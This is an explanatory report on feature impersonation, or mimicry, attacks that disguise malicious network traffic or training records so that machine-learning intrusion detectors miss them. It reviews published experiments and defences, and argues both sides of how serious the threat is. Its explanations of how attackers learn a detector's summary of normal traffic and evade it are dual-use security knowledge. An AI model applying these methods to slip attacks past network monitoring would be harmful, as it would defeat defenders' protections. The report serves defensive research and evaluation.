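# Feature impersonation against machine-learning intrusion detection

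## How a learned detector reads traffic, and what impersonation means

A network intrusion detection system (NIDS) is software that monitors network traffic and raises an alert when some of it looks like an attack. Older systems search for patterns that an expert wrote. A learned detector learns from examples to distinguish hostile traffic from ordinary traffic, using measurements such as how long a connection lasted and how many bytes each side sent. Each measurement is called a feature.

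Feature impersonation means giving malicious traffic, or records later used as training data, feature values typical of benign traffic. Some researchers consider it a basic weakness of any detector that judges traffic by its measurements, while others argue that most published attacks assume capabilities that real attackers lack. Other work tries to contain the problem by checking whether the feature values in a record are valid, agree with one another and match the traffic they describe.

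### From packets to an alert

Suppose a computer outside a company connects to the company's login server and tries a stolen password. (The example and its numbers are invented.) The two machines exchange packets, the small units in which networks carry data. A program on the network groups the packets from that connection and summarizes them in a flow record. *A Novel Perturb-ability Score* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2024) describes a flow as aggregating facts about packets without inspecting their content. This lets a detector keep up with a busy network, but it also means the detector never receives the password.

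| Feature | Value |
|---|---|
| Duration | 4 seconds |
| Packets sent by the client | 40 |
| Bytes sent by the client | 2,400 |
| Bytes returned by the server | 6,000 |
| Bytes per second | 2,100 |
| Connections from this client to this server in the last minute | 95 |

The fifth value can be calculated from three of the others: (2,400 + 6,000) / 4 = 2,100. This is a derived-feature identity. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) lists the same equation as one of eight that hold for every unmodified test flow in its data.

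Many models cannot use raw traffic measurements, because a value of 6,000 bytes would outweigh one of 4 seconds. So the software rescales each column, usually by subtracting the column's average in the training data and dividing by its standard deviation. If client bytes average 1,200 with a standard deviation of 600, then 2,400 becomes (2,400 − 1,200) / 600 = 2. The software also converts categories such as the protocol into columns of zeros and ones. The resulting row of numbers is the feature vector, which the model turns into a score from 0 (benign) to 1 (malicious). If the operator has set a threshold of 0.80, a score of 0.93 sends an alert to an analyst.

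Li (2026), in *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance*, points out that an uncalibrated score of 0.87 does not mean the detector is right on 87% of similar flows. Li studies a newer kind of detector, a large language model that reads the flow record as text, but the underlying measurements are the same as in older detectors.

Any model scores the connection using only that row, so two connections with identical rows get identical scores, whatever the people behind them intended. An attacker using impersonation tries to exploit this.

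### What the detector learns from

A signature-based detector compares traffic with known attack patterns. It gives few false alarms on well-defined attacks but misses new ones, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2023). An anomaly-based detector learns what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it. It can catch new attacks, but the border between normal and abnormal is hard to draw, so false alarms can be frequent. A supervised detector learns from flows labeled benign or malicious and places a boundary between the two groups. Common choices are neural networks and tree ensembles, which combine many decision trees. Random forest and XGBoost are the tree ensembles that appear most often in this literature.

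What impersonation requires depends on the type of detector. A signature that matches on packet content does not use flow statistics. To evade an anomaly-based detector, a malicious flow has to come close to normal traffic. To evade a supervised detector, it only has to fall on the benign side of the decision boundary, possibly in a region where no real benign flow has ever been.

Supervised detectors need labelled flows, and most published experiments take them from a few public benchmark datasets. NSL-KDD, the oldest still in wide use, is a cleaned version of data from a 1999 competition. UNSW-NB15 holds about 2.5 million records, including about 320,000 attacks in nine categories. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri et al., 2026) uses two datasets, CIC-IDS2017 and N-BaIoT. CIC-IDS2017 contains labelled benign and malicious flows, while N-BaIoT combines ordinary traffic from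 internet-connected devices with the activity of two botnets, Mirai and BASHLITE. CSE-CIC-IDS2018 covers password guessing and denial-of-service attacks alongside benign traffic. RT-IoT2022 also comes from internet-connected devices, and HIKARI-2021 focuses on encrypted traffic. MCFP, from the Malware Capture Facility Project at Stratosphere Lab, consists of raw packet captures of benign and malware traffic, so researchers must compute the features themselves. Several of the datasets' tables contain errors, and corrected versions of CIC-IDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 exist.

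### Attacks before and after training

Evasion means getting malicious traffic past a detector that has already been trained. In the invented example, the attacker leaves the model unchanged and alters the connection's behavior until its row scores 0.70 and triggers no alert.

Poisoning means tampering with the data from which the detector learns. Attackers have this opportunity because ordinary traffic changes over time, and operators may retrain the detector on recent data to keep up. Poisoning can create a backdoor, which leaves the detector working normally except when a chosen pattern is present. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) observe in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both the training data and the later input. This requirement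 is hard to meet, but an attacker who can send traffic into a network may meet part of it if the detector retrains on that network's traffic.

Studies also differ in how much they assume the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and the model's internals. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about these and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, typically of the features but not the model. An adaptive attacker knows which defence is in place and plans around it, which Vassilev and colleagues count as part of the white-box case.

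The most important distinction for reading the experiments is whether an attack changes the features or the traffic. In a feature-space attack, the researcher edits the feature vector directly. In a traffic-space attack, also called a problem-space attack, the researcher changes real packets, and the extractor then computes the features from them. elShehaby and Matrawy stress that the second kind requires much more, because the attacker must find traffic that yields the wanted values, the effect must survive extraction and rescaling, and the traffic must still do its harm.

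Feature-space attacks are common because they are far easier to run. In one example, *Understanding AI Methods for Intrusion Detection and Cryptographic Leakage* (2026) identifies the features that most influence a detector, moves their values in malicious test records into the range usual for benign traffic, and tests the detector again. It calls this mimicry. No packet was sent, and the procedure does not establish that an attack with those values could exist. Nassiri et al. treat their own evasion results as a weakness of the model, not as evidence that every altered record could be real network traffic.

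Li repairs each altered record so that its counts, totals, averages and rates agree with one another. Realistic records must be consistent in this way, but Li warns that a consistent record may still not correspond to any possible sequence of packets.

### What the attacker can change

*Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (Li, 2026) classifies traffic features by how much control an attacker at one end of a connection has over them. Directly controllable features depend only on what the attacker's own machine does, such as the packets and bytes it sends. Indirectly controllable features are statistics over several flows, which the attacker can shift only by behaving differently for a while. Uncontrollable features depend on the other machine, the network path or the monitoring system.

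In the invented flow, the packets and bytes from the client are directly controllable. The 95 recent connections are indirectly controllable, since they reflect a whole run of behaviour. The 6,000 bytes from the server are out of reach in this scheme, although what a client asks for plainly has some influence on what a server returns. Li's counts for five datasets look like this:

| Dataset | Features | Direct | Indirect | Uncontrollable |
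|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 41 | 20 | 9 | 12 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 41 | 15 | 11 | 15 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 25 | 14 | 7 | 4 |
| RT-IoT2022 | 83 | 27 | 32 | 24 |
| HIKARI-2021 | 82 | 25 | 32 | 25 |

The share of features an attacker can directly control ranges from 30% in HIKARI-2021 to 56% in the 25-feature version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018. These figures depend on judgement, and the line between direct and indirect features is not sharp. Li defines indirect features as statistics over several flows, yet the table's examples include the sending rate of a single flow, which is calculated from its bytes and duration. An attacker who controls those two features can also change the rate. Li's later paper addresses this by tracing which features are fixed functions of controllable ones.

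elShehaby and Matrawy approach the same question with a number, the Perturb-ability Score. It runs from 0, for a feature that is extremely hard to change in real traffic without breaking the attack or the connection, to 1, for one that is open to change. Five factors go into it, and the score is the fifth root of their product:

- The first is 0 if the feature identifies the protocol, gives a critical address or port, or defines what the connection does, and 1 otherwise.
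- The second rises with the number of values the feature can take.
- The third falls as the feature correlates with more of the others: with n correlated features it equals 0.5 + 0.5/2ⁿ.
- The fourth is 0 for features of the server's replies or of other flows, unless they correlate with something the attacker sends.
- The fifth drops to one half for means, standard deviations and other statistics that depend on the whole flow.

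If any factor is zero, the whole score is zero. The cut-off for "high" is 0.87, the fifth root of one half, so a feature can have one factor at its half-way mark and still count as highly changeable. In UNSW-NB15, 18 of 47 features are highly changeable, 4 are in between and 25 score zero. In the improved CSE-CIC-IDS2018, 31 of 88 are highly changeable, 19 are in between and 38 score zero. elShehaby and Matrawy concede that some of their thresholds may look arbitrary and invite practitioners to adjust them.

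The two schemes do not always agree. Li gives the protocol field as an example of a directly controllable feature in RT-IoT2022, which is literally true because the sender picks the protocol. elShehaby and Matrawy give every protocol field a zero, because an attack on a web server fails if it stops using the server's protocol. Their approach is more useful for judging impersonation because it considers whether the attack still works after the attacker changes a value.

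### Why a flow record is not a picture

Much of the theory of attacks on learned models comes from image recognition, where a change too small to see can make a model mislabel a photograph. Images are easy to attack this way because all pixels share the same scale, typically 0 to 255 per colour channel, and an attacker can change one pixel without changing the others.

Tables are less uniform. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) explains that they mix categories with numbers, which have different scales and distributions. The columns in a flow record also depend on one another. Nobody can lengthen a connection while shortening all the gaps between its packets, and the invented flow cannot keep a rate of 2,100 bytes per second if its duration doubles and its byte counts do not change.

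Attack methods developed for images tend to ignore all this. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) ran one of them, HopSkipJumpAttack, on a table with a categorical feature for connection state. Without constraints, the altered records were spread over the categories at roughly 800 each. This bore little resemblance to the original data, a sign that many of the records were invalid. A constrained version produced records that followed the table's logic. The problem extends beyond network data. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) reviewed 53 studies and found that 33 considered which features can change and 38 respected valid types and ranges. Only 13 did both and also accounted for the relations between features.

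An attacker can, however, alter a flow record more freely than a photograph in one respect. An altered photograph has to look unaltered to a person, so the change must be tiny, but nobody looks at a flow record that way. elShehaby and Matrawy note that only the meaning of the attack must stay the same, so individual features may change greatly. A study that permits only small changes can therefore give the attacker too much freedom, by allowing impossible rows, and too little, by ruling out large changes that real traffic could produce.

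### The name, and its place in NIST's taxonomy

"Feature impersonation" is not an established term. In security, "impersonation" usually refers to faking an identity. *A Comprehensive Evaluation and Practice of System Penetration Testing* (2025), for example, uses it for forging network addresses and for posing as a legitimate user. Copying benign measurements goes by other names.

The oldest term for impersonation is "mimicry attack". *Analyzing and Improving Performance of a Class of Anomaly-based Intrusion Detectors* (2004) credits the attack to Wagner, who used it to expose a weakness in stide, a detector that compares short sequences of a program's system calls with those from normal runs. The term later spread to other data. In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), which concerns malicious Android apps, a mimicry attack alters malware samples to make them as similar as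 possible to benign ones. "Blending" usually refers to packets whose byte statistics match a network's normal profile. *Utilising Flow Aggregation to Classify Benign Imitating Attacks* (Hindy, Atkinson and colleagues, 2021) describes attacks that imitate benign behaviour. *IDSMorph* (2026) separates imitation of packets from imitation of interactions, where the attacker also copies how legitimate users move between services. This matters because a flow can look normal on its own but belong to a sequence of visits that no ordinary user would make.

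These terms all describe evasion and don't easily cover training records that carry benign values, so this report uses a broader one.

NIST's taxonomy has classes for both sides. On 9 November 2026, NIST published a new draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Hamin and four co-authors (2026), with comments due by 18 December. Like the March 2025 edition, the draft sorts attacks by type of learning method, stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. According to NIST's announcement (2026), the draft focuses on agentic systems, which are AI systems that take actions, and includes a new index of attacks on them. The class definitions and identifiers in the March 2025 edition place feature impersonation as follows.

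| What the impersonation does | Class in the 2025 edition |
|---|---|
| Malicious traffic passes a finished detector | Evasion (NISTAML.022), or black-box evasion (NISTAML.025) |
| Training records make the detector miss a few chosen targets | Targeted poisoning (NISTAML.024) |
| Training records make it miss whatever carries a pattern | Backdoor poisoning (NISTAML.023), or clean-label backdoor (NISTAML.021) if the attacker does not control the labels |
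| Training records degrade the detector as a whole | Data poisoning (NISTAML.013) |

The first three rows are integrity violations in NIST's terms, because the system gives answers that suit the attacker. The last row is an availability breakdown, because a detector that is wrong often enough is useless. Vassilev and colleagues add that altered examples of any cybersecurity data must respect the constraints of the application, and that methods from continuous domains such as images tend to produce infeasible examples.

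### Measures, and the price of a false alarm

At a given threshold, a detector's detection rate is the share of attacks it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of benign flows it flags. Papers often call the detection rate "recall". They often combine it with precision, the share of alerts that are real attacks, into F1, the harmonic mean of the two.

A third number, the attack success rate, is the share of malicious records that the detector labels benign after the attack. Papers compute it in different ways. If a detector catches 90 of 100 malicious flows before the attack, and only 45 of those 90 afterwards, it now misses 55 of the 100, including the 10 it missed before. That gives a success rate of 55%. Li counts only the flows the detector caught before the attack, which gives 45 of 90, or 50%. The gap is small for a strong detector but grows for a weak one, because the first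 method includes flows that the detector already missed before the attack.

The false-positive rate deserves more attention than it usually gets because benign traffic is so plentiful. At a rate of 1%, a million benign flows a day produce 10,000 false alerts. If the same day brings 100 malicious flows and the detector catches 90, analysts face 10,090 alerts, of which fewer than one in a hundred is real. The false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.01% for nearly half of the alerts to be real. People commit the base-rate fallacy when they judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy and forget how rare attacks are. The 2004 paper on stide concludes that enough false positives make a detector useless, and adds that an attacker might provoke them on purpose during an intrusion.

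The same arithmetic limits how much a defender can counter impersonation by lowering the threshold. Lowering it from 0.80 to just under 0.70 would catch the disguised login attempt, but it would also flag every benign flow that scores between those values. If just half a percent of benign flows fall in that band, the analysts get another 5,000 false alerts a day.

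## The case that impersonation is a basic weakness of learned detectors

Some researchers think a better model or more training would not remove the weakness to impersonation, because it comes from a limit all learned detectors share. They argue that no detector can store everything about normal behaviour, so each one keeps a summary, such as a set of flow statistics or a list of familiar event sequences. An attacker who knows what kind of summary a detector uses can build a similar one. Because the detector checks behaviour only against its summary, any attack that fits the summary will pass.

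That last step needs little defence, because a model gives identical rows identical scores. The argument depends more on whether an outsider can learn the summary and whether an attack can match it and still do harm. Researchers have been testing both since 2002, at first on detectors much simpler than today's.

### Attacks that look like a normal program

Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, first stated the argument in full. Their target was pH, a detector that ran on a single computer and monitored system calls rather than network traffic. System calls are the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file or send data. During training, pH recorded the runs of six consecutive calls that a program normally makes. Afterwards it counted unfamiliar runs, raised an alarm when there were many, and slowed the program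 down.

This summary leaves out each call's arguments, so opening a harmless file looks the same as opening the password file. It also leaves out whether the call succeeded. An attacker can therefore pad a harmful sequence with calls that do nothing, to try to make every run of six calls look familiar.

Wagner and Soto assumed that the attacker knows how pH works, because the code of any popular detector will leak. They also assumed that the attacker can guess most of the list of normal runs, since the same software on the same operating system behaves in much the same way everywhere. Finally, they assumed that the attacker can take control of a program without causing an unusual system call, as happens in many break-ins. They argued that these assumptions were reasonable but did not measure how well an attacker could predict the list on a particular machine.

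They then expressed the problem in terms of sets. Let A be the set of all call sequences that raise no alarm, and M the set of all sequences that achieve the attacker's goal. A mimicry attack exists exactly when A and M share at least one sequence. For pH, a finite-state machine can recognise each set, so a program can search for an overlap efficiently, and theirs took less than a second.

The notation is also useful beyond system calls. A defender can shrink A by keeping a tighter record of normal behaviour, though this usually causes more false alarms. An attacker can enlarge M by finding other ways to do the same damage, or by settling for different damage. With network flows, M is much harder to write down, because it would have to describe all the traffic that could carry out an attack.

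Wagner and Soto trained pH on a file server that handled hundreds of downloads over two days. They picked a published attack on that server more or less at random, and pH detected it. They then searched for a disguised version that pH would accept, but found none, because three of the attack's calls never occurred in the server's normal operation and padding could not hide them. So they changed the attack's goal to one that did comparable harm without those calls. After a few hours of work, they had a sequence in which every run of six calls had appeared in the training data, so pH would have missed it at any alarm threshold.

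In the failed search, a narrow record of normal behaviour stopped the attack as written, and the researchers got past it only by changing the attack's goal. They never built a working version of the disguised attack, but they checked its sequence with stide, a related and stricter detector, and found no mismatches. They tested one attack on one program under one operating system, and wrote that it was "not clear how serious a threat" mimicry would be in practice.

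They did not think older detectors were any safer. They called it "child's play" to evade signatures by varying the attack a little. They did expect attackers to adapt to learned detectors if these became common. The attack they had picked was a small piece of evidence for this, because it included by default a step for escaping a weak but widespread protective measure.

### Attacks that look like normal packets

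*Polymorphic Blending Attacks* (Fogla, Sharif and colleagues, 2006) applied the argument to network traffic. It explained that a network detector's summary of normal traffic has to be crude because the traffic's grammar and meaning are difficult to model and a detector on a fast link has little time for each packet. The detector therefore uses quick statistics such as packet sizes and the frequency of each byte value.

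PAYL, the detector they tested, learns how often each byte value occurs in normal packets, with separate profiles for different services and packet lengths. A second version counts pairs of neighbouring bytes. Attack code tends to stand out in either version because, unlike web traffic, it does not consist mainly of printable characters. Earlier tools defeated signatures by making each copy of an attack look different from the last, but the copies still did not look normal. A blending attack re-encodes and pads its contents until the byte frequencies match those of normal traffic.

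The attacker in this study already controls a computer that regularly communicates with the target, and can watch that traffic. They know the target's network uses PAYL, and they know how PAYL learns. They do not know its alarm threshold, but they can estimate it from the number of false alarms operators usually tolerate.

With those advantages, the attacker needed very little data to learn PAYL's profile. PAYL trained on 14 days of web traffic, but the attacker's copy settled after 8 to 14 packets when it counted single bytes and after 18 to 40 when it counted byte pairs. PAYL scored the disguised packets as somewhat more suspicious than the copy predicted, but the difference was too small to matter.

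Fogla and colleagues built their packets from a real attack and compared them with the output of an older disguising tool. PAYL could catch everything from the older tool while wrongly flagging only one normal packet in 10,000. At the same setting, a single large blended packet got through.

A lower threshold made the attack harder but didn't stop it. When PAYL flagged one normal packet in ten, the attacker had to spread the attack over two to seven packets at the two larger packet sizes. At the smallest size, the attack took 12 or 17 packets, and one of the method's two variants failed against each version of PAYL. But a detector that flags one normal packet in ten would be unusable. Counting pairs of bytes helped the detector only slightly, because normal packets vary so much in their byte pairs that the operator has to set a high threshold to avoid constant alarms.

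These results are good evidence that an attacker can learn a simple summary quickly, provided the attacker can see the right traffic and knows which statistics the detector uses. Fogla and colleagues thought the defender could hide the statistics. A detector might count pairs of bytes separated by some distance, and choose the distance at random during training. It would still keep only a summary, but an attacker who knew the method would have to guess the distance. With several such detectors, the attacker would have to satisfy all of them at once. Preliminary tests looked promising, though each added detector increased the overhead. They also noted that slower detectors, which look for executable code inside packets, might catch a blended attack.

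### Why an attacker might imitate benign data

pH and PAYL are anomaly detectors, so an attack has to look normal to evade them. An attack on a supervised detector does not have to look normal, so it is not obvious why the attacker would use imitation.

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013) models an attacker who looks for the change to a malicious sample that lowers the detector's score the most, within a limit on the total amount of change. A model learns its scores from examples, so its scores are more or less accidental in regions where it had none. The attacker's search can enter such a region and get stuck on a flat stretch where every small change gives the same malicious verdict. If the attacker is working from a copy of the detector they built themselves, the copy may also classify a sample in that region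 as benign when the real detector does not.

Biggio and colleagues therefore had the attacker search for places where known benign samples lie close together, as well as for a low score. The copy and the real detector were both trained on plenty of examples there, so they are likely to give similar scores, and those scores are likely to be low. The researchers called this the mimicry component, after the earlier mimicry attacks on intrusion detectors. The route towards benign data is less direct, however, and may require more changes.

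They tested the idea on malicious PDF files, not on network traffic. Their detectors counted how often certain keywords appeared in a file, and the attacker could add keywords but not remove any. They used 500 malicious and 500 benign files and fixed the false-positive rate at 0.5%.

Whether imitation helped depended on the detector. A linear model, which adds up weighted keyword counts, almost always failed after 5 to 10 additions, and mimicry hindered the attack. Mimicry helped against models with curved boundaries. Neural networks had looked the most secure until the researchers added it, because the plain search had been stalling on flat regions. Their apparent security came from the weakness of the attack, which is a reason to distrust any report of robustness that rests on a single attack method.

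The study also found that an attacker who trained a copy of the detector on only 100 files, labeled by the real detector, did nearly as well as one with full knowledge of it. However, those files came from the same collection as the detector's training data, and many attackers could not expect to have such similar data.

The original argument therefore understates the problem for supervised detectors. An attack can evade them by fitting the summary of benign data or by falling in a region that the detector never learned about. Biggio and colleagues proposed to close off those regions by drawing the boundary tightly around the benign samples, though they expected this to raise the false-positive rate. The attacker would then have to imitate benign samples, which might be impossible because a malicious packet still has to contain a working exploit.

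### Consistent records, then real packets

In *FENCE*, Chernikova and Oprea (2019) changed related features together so that a record's totals, averages and ratios still agreed. They attacked a neural network trained on CTU-13, a dataset that mixes a university's ordinary traffic with botnet connections. Their attacker had full knowledge of the model and hid the botnet's activity by adding connections, without removing any. Before the attack, the model caught 397 of 407 malicious test records. When large enough changes were allowed, the attack succeeded 99% of the time, in one example with only 12 extra connections. Chernikova and Oprea changed only features computed from connection logs and sent no traffic.

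In *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2021) altered the packets in recorded attack traffic, using only changes a sender could make, and let the detector extract its features as usual. Their main target was Kitsune, an anomaly detector built from small neural networks. An attacker who knew Kitsune's features, but nothing about its model, got more than 97% of the previously detected traffic through in three of six types of attack, but only 56% for distributed denial-of-service traffic. That traffic starts out so far from normal that the permitted changes could not always bring it close enough to evade detection.

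Han and colleagues also tested attackers who knew none of the features and had to guess. Their success ranged from 33% to 83%. This is probably the best early evidence that an attacker can succeed with a poor idea of which features the detector uses, though guessing lowered success considerably, from 98% to 36% for port scans.

They then replayed the altered traffic on a test network, and every attack still achieved its effect, although the floods lost some of their bandwidth and some attacks took longer. Because they tested the attacks on a network, this study is much stronger evidence than an experiment on edited records, even though the researchers prepared the changes offline.

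Two other results from Han and colleagues complicate this case. When they switched from Kitsune's per-packet statistics to flow features, which most of the public datasets use, success against six models ranged from 26% to 85%, and most results were below 50%. They also compared copying benign records with aiming for the uncertain region near the model's boundary. Aiming for the boundary usually worked better, by 10 to 20%, so closely imitating benign traffic was not the most efficient way to evade these detectors.

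### Two tests from March 2026

The two most recent tests both use ordinary supervised detectors and flow-style records. One is the mimicry experiment in *Understanding AI Methods for Intrusion Detection and Cryptographic Leakage*, which changes the most influential features of malicious records. If a feature's value falls outside the middle 90% of benign traffic, the experiment moves it to the nearest edge of that range.

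The main measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines precision and recall over all possible thresholds. A perfect detector scores 1.

| Features confined to the benign range | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9983 |
| 5 most influential | 0.6148 |
| 10 most influential | 0.5790 |
| 20 most influential | 0.6307 |

In the worst case, recall fell from about 99% to 34%, and the detector missed more than 41,000 attacks. This impersonation was mild, since it made the malicious records less extreme in a few columns but not typical of benign traffic. The size of the fall suggests that the detector had learned to recognise attacks mainly by their extreme values.

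The result is weaker evidence of what a real attacker could do. Choosing the most influential features requires access to the detector or a good copy of it. An attacker can control some of those features only indirectly, and the experiment edited their values without producing any traffic. The paper also does not name the classifier or explicitly identify the dataset used in this test, although the feature names match NSL-KDD.

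Another experiment in the same paper suggests that impersonation may not be the whole explanation. Models trained on one half of a dataset reached only about 70% accuracy on the other half, with no attacker involved. Detectors that perform this badly on ordinary unseen data would probably perform badly on almost any altered record.

The other study, *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues, 2026), describes an attack called D2TC. The attack moves a malicious record step by step towards the average benign record and stops as soon as a substitute detector labels it benign. It directly alters only three of the 13 features, all of which the attacker's own machine determines, and keeps the values within valid limits.

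Debicha and colleagues used two datasets recorded on test networks of internet-connected devices, ToN-IoT and BoT-IoT. They trained four kinds of detector: a decision tree, a random forest, XGBoost and a nearest-neighbour model, which labels a record according to the most similar records in its training data. Before the attack, all four scored above 90% on precision, recall and F1.

In the study's scenario, the attacker cannot see the defender's model or training data, so they study the target from outside, build a similar network, record its traffic and train a substitute detector. In the experiments, however, the researchers split each dataset in two and gave the attacker one half. The substitute therefore learned from the same network, devices and attacks as the real detector, and their performance differed by about 1% at most. An outsider who had to reconstruct someone else's network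 would be unlikely to get so close.

Under these conditions, the attack reduced XGBoost's detection of distributed denial-of-service traffic from 100% to 14% on BoT-IoT and from 96% to 38% on ToN-IoT. Detection of backdoor traffic fell from above 90% to below 10% for every model. Many records evaded detection after the first small step, long before they resembled the benign average.

Debicha and colleagues also built a defence that screens records before they reach the detector. It uses 13 small models, one for each feature, and combines their votes with one of two standard rules, Bayesian or Dempster-Shafer. The table gives detection rates averaged over four substitute models.

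| Defender's detector | Under attack | With defence, Bayesian rule | With defence, Dempster-Shafer rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 49% | 68% | 68% |
| Decision tree | 52% | 60% | 63% |
| Random forest | 53% | 67% | 70% |
| XGBoost | 64% | 70% | 74% |

The defence recovered only part of the loss, even though the researchers had trained it on records made by the attack it was meant to stop. In one pairing of models, the Bayesian version reduced detection from 50% to 39%. These results support the view that the weakness is hard to patch afterwards, at least with a screen that checks one feature at a time.

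Debicha and colleagues describe D2TC as an attack on raw network traffic, but in their experiments they edited records taken from the datasets. They do not report sending any packets or checking that the altered attacks still did their harm. D2TC as tested is therefore a feature-space attack and, as with other such attacks, real traffic may not be able to match its records.

Experiments on finished flow records also leave out a practical difficulty. A flow's final statistics exist only once the connection is over, but a live attacker has to act while it is still going on. This limitation has a large effect in the related problem of disguising traffic from censors. *NetGuise* (Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2026) reports that disguised connections passed for a chosen application about 82% of the time when changes could be planned with the connection's whole opening in view. When each packet had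 to be altered before the next was seen, the rate fell to 33.2% on one dataset and 5.6% on another.

### Summaries that fewer attacks fit

Even if every detector keeps a summary, designers can choose one that is harder to match, as *IDSMorph* recently attempted. Most detectors learn a single model of normal traffic before installation. IDSMorph is installed first, then uses the network's own traffic to build and keep updating a separate model for each service, such as a search page or a file server. It compares each access with the usual behaviour of both clients and servers, on a local and a global scale, so copying the packets of a normal visit is not enough to evade it.

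IDSMorph is designed for an attacker who knows which services the network offers and how people typically use them, and whose malicious flows may resemble legitimate ones. In Wagner and Soto's terms, it is meant to make A so small that little of M remains inside it, while tracking changes in normal traffic closely enough to avoid frequent false alarms.

In a month-long trial, a team of human testers attacked a network without telling the defenders what they would do or when. IDSMorph reached an F1 score of 0.9999. When the researchers added heavy background traffic, its score stayed above 0.99, while competing detectors fell below 0.05. These results count against the idea that a learned detector must fail once attackers can choose their methods. But the testers could use any strategy, and nothing required them to study IDSMorph's summary and imitate it, as Wagner and Soto's attacker would.

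IDSMorph treats the behaviour of the majority of devices as normal, so its designers also assume that the attacker controls fewer than half of them. An attacker who controlled more than half would not need to imitate normal behaviour, because the detector would learn the attacker's behaviour as normal.

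## The case that published attacks overstate the danger

Much of the recent evidence that learned detectors have a basic weakness comes from records that researchers edited, not from traffic anyone sent. Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, surveyed attacks on these detectors published up to March 2021. Only five of the roughly three dozen studies altered traffic. Apruzzese and colleagues worried that the volume of this research might mislead defenders into thinking that no learned detector is reliable.

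Critics of this literature argue that the edited feature values may not match any possible traffic, that attackers rarely know the features or see the detector's output, that changing the traffic may stop the attack from working, and that the benchmark data contain errors.

### Edited values may match no possible traffic

An attacker cannot set the values in a flow record one at a time, because changing a packet usually alters several of them. If the client in the invented login example sent larger packets, its total bytes, average packet size and bytes per second would all rise. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) credits Pierazzi and colleagues with describing these unwanted changes, which they called side-effect features. They also set four conditions for a realistic attack: the attacker has a way to make the change, the altered object keeps its meaning, the change survives preprocessing,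 and the result looks plausible. Experiments that skip these conditions systematically overestimate what attackers can achieve.

Side effects can help or hurt the attacker, who cannot control which. elShehaby and Matrawy point out that side effects can undermine the evasion that caused them. They also grade attacks by realism. The least realistic attacks edit records and ignore the rules that link features, while somewhat more realistic ones follow those rules. More realistic still are attacks that alter packets in ways the network accepts, and the most realistic also keep the attack harmful.

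*Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) used an existing method to disguise traffic from internet-connected devices. The disguise lost effectiveness when the researchers saved the altered traffic records as packet captures and read them back in. This limits the practical threat from that method, though the researchers expect sturdier attacks may survive the conversion.

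Even when an attack produces an impossible record, a possible one might still evade detection. elShehaby and Matrawy used records from UNSW-NB15 to rerun two published attacks that respect network constraints, and the attacks still succeeded 20% and 60% of the time. There is also evidence from traffic besides the tests by Han and colleagues. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* reports that an attack by Tan and colleagues evaded most of the classifiers tested at least 64.2% of the time, even though the attacker had to decide on each change as the packets went out. Success rates from edited records are poor estimates of the risk, but attacks can still succeed when researchers test them with packets.

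### Attackers rarely see the detector at work

Apruzzese and colleagues list five things an attacker might know or control, which they call powers. They assume the attacker already controls a machine inside the network and wants to stay hidden.

| Power | Their assessment |
|---|---|
| Access to the training data | Mostly unrealistic |
| Knowledge of the features | Partial knowledge is realistic, but full knowledge is very hard to get |
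| Knowledge of the trained model | Unlikely |
| Feedback from the detector | Hard to get, and usually limited |
| Ability to alter what the detector reads | Realistic for traffic, but not for the features themselves |

Feedback matters most because many black-box attacks depend on learning the detector's verdicts. A detector sends its alerts to administrators, not to whoever sent the traffic. An attacker might infer a verdict if the network automatically blocks whatever the detector flags, or might break into the administrators' console. They could also buy the same commercial product and experiment on it privately, but they would have to find out which product the target uses and imitate the target's network. Testing on the real system is risky because every attempt creates more suspicious traffic that other defences could detect.

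A detector that runs on the attacker's own computer is much easier to study than a network detector on a protected server, which outsiders cannot freely test. Apruzzese and colleagues describe an attack on the phishing filter in Google's Chrome browser, which anyone could install and test without limit. Researchers worked out how the filter judged pages, then disguised a malicious page so that its score fell from 0.99 to 0.45.

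Many published attacks also use gradients, which show how a small change in each feature would affect the model's score. According to *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), there is no concrete evidence that a real attacker has ever used gradients to evade intrusion detection. This somewhat supports the critics, though a successful evasion would leave little evidence.

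elShehaby and Matrawy reviewed attacks published since 2022 and identified three fairly practical approaches, each with a catch:

- An attacker can change packets blindly, without knowing the model or its features. The changes may make the traffic easier to detect, and the attacker has no way of finding out.
- An attacker can look for indirect signs of how the detector reacts, such as slower responses or dropped packets. These signs also depend on network load and hardware, and watching them for long enough raises the risk of discovery.
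- An attacker can train a substitute detector on similar traffic. The example they review, an earlier attack by Debicha's group, gives the attacker half of the target's training dataset.

Attackers may also have outdated knowledge of the detector. elShehaby and Matrawy trained two neural networks and a support vector machine on the CSE-CIC-IDS2018 dataset and retrained them daily. Attacks calculated with full knowledge of the current model greatly reduced accuracy. When that knowledge was a day old, accuracy and F1 stayed above 90% for all three detectors, even though the retraining data contained no examples of the attacks.

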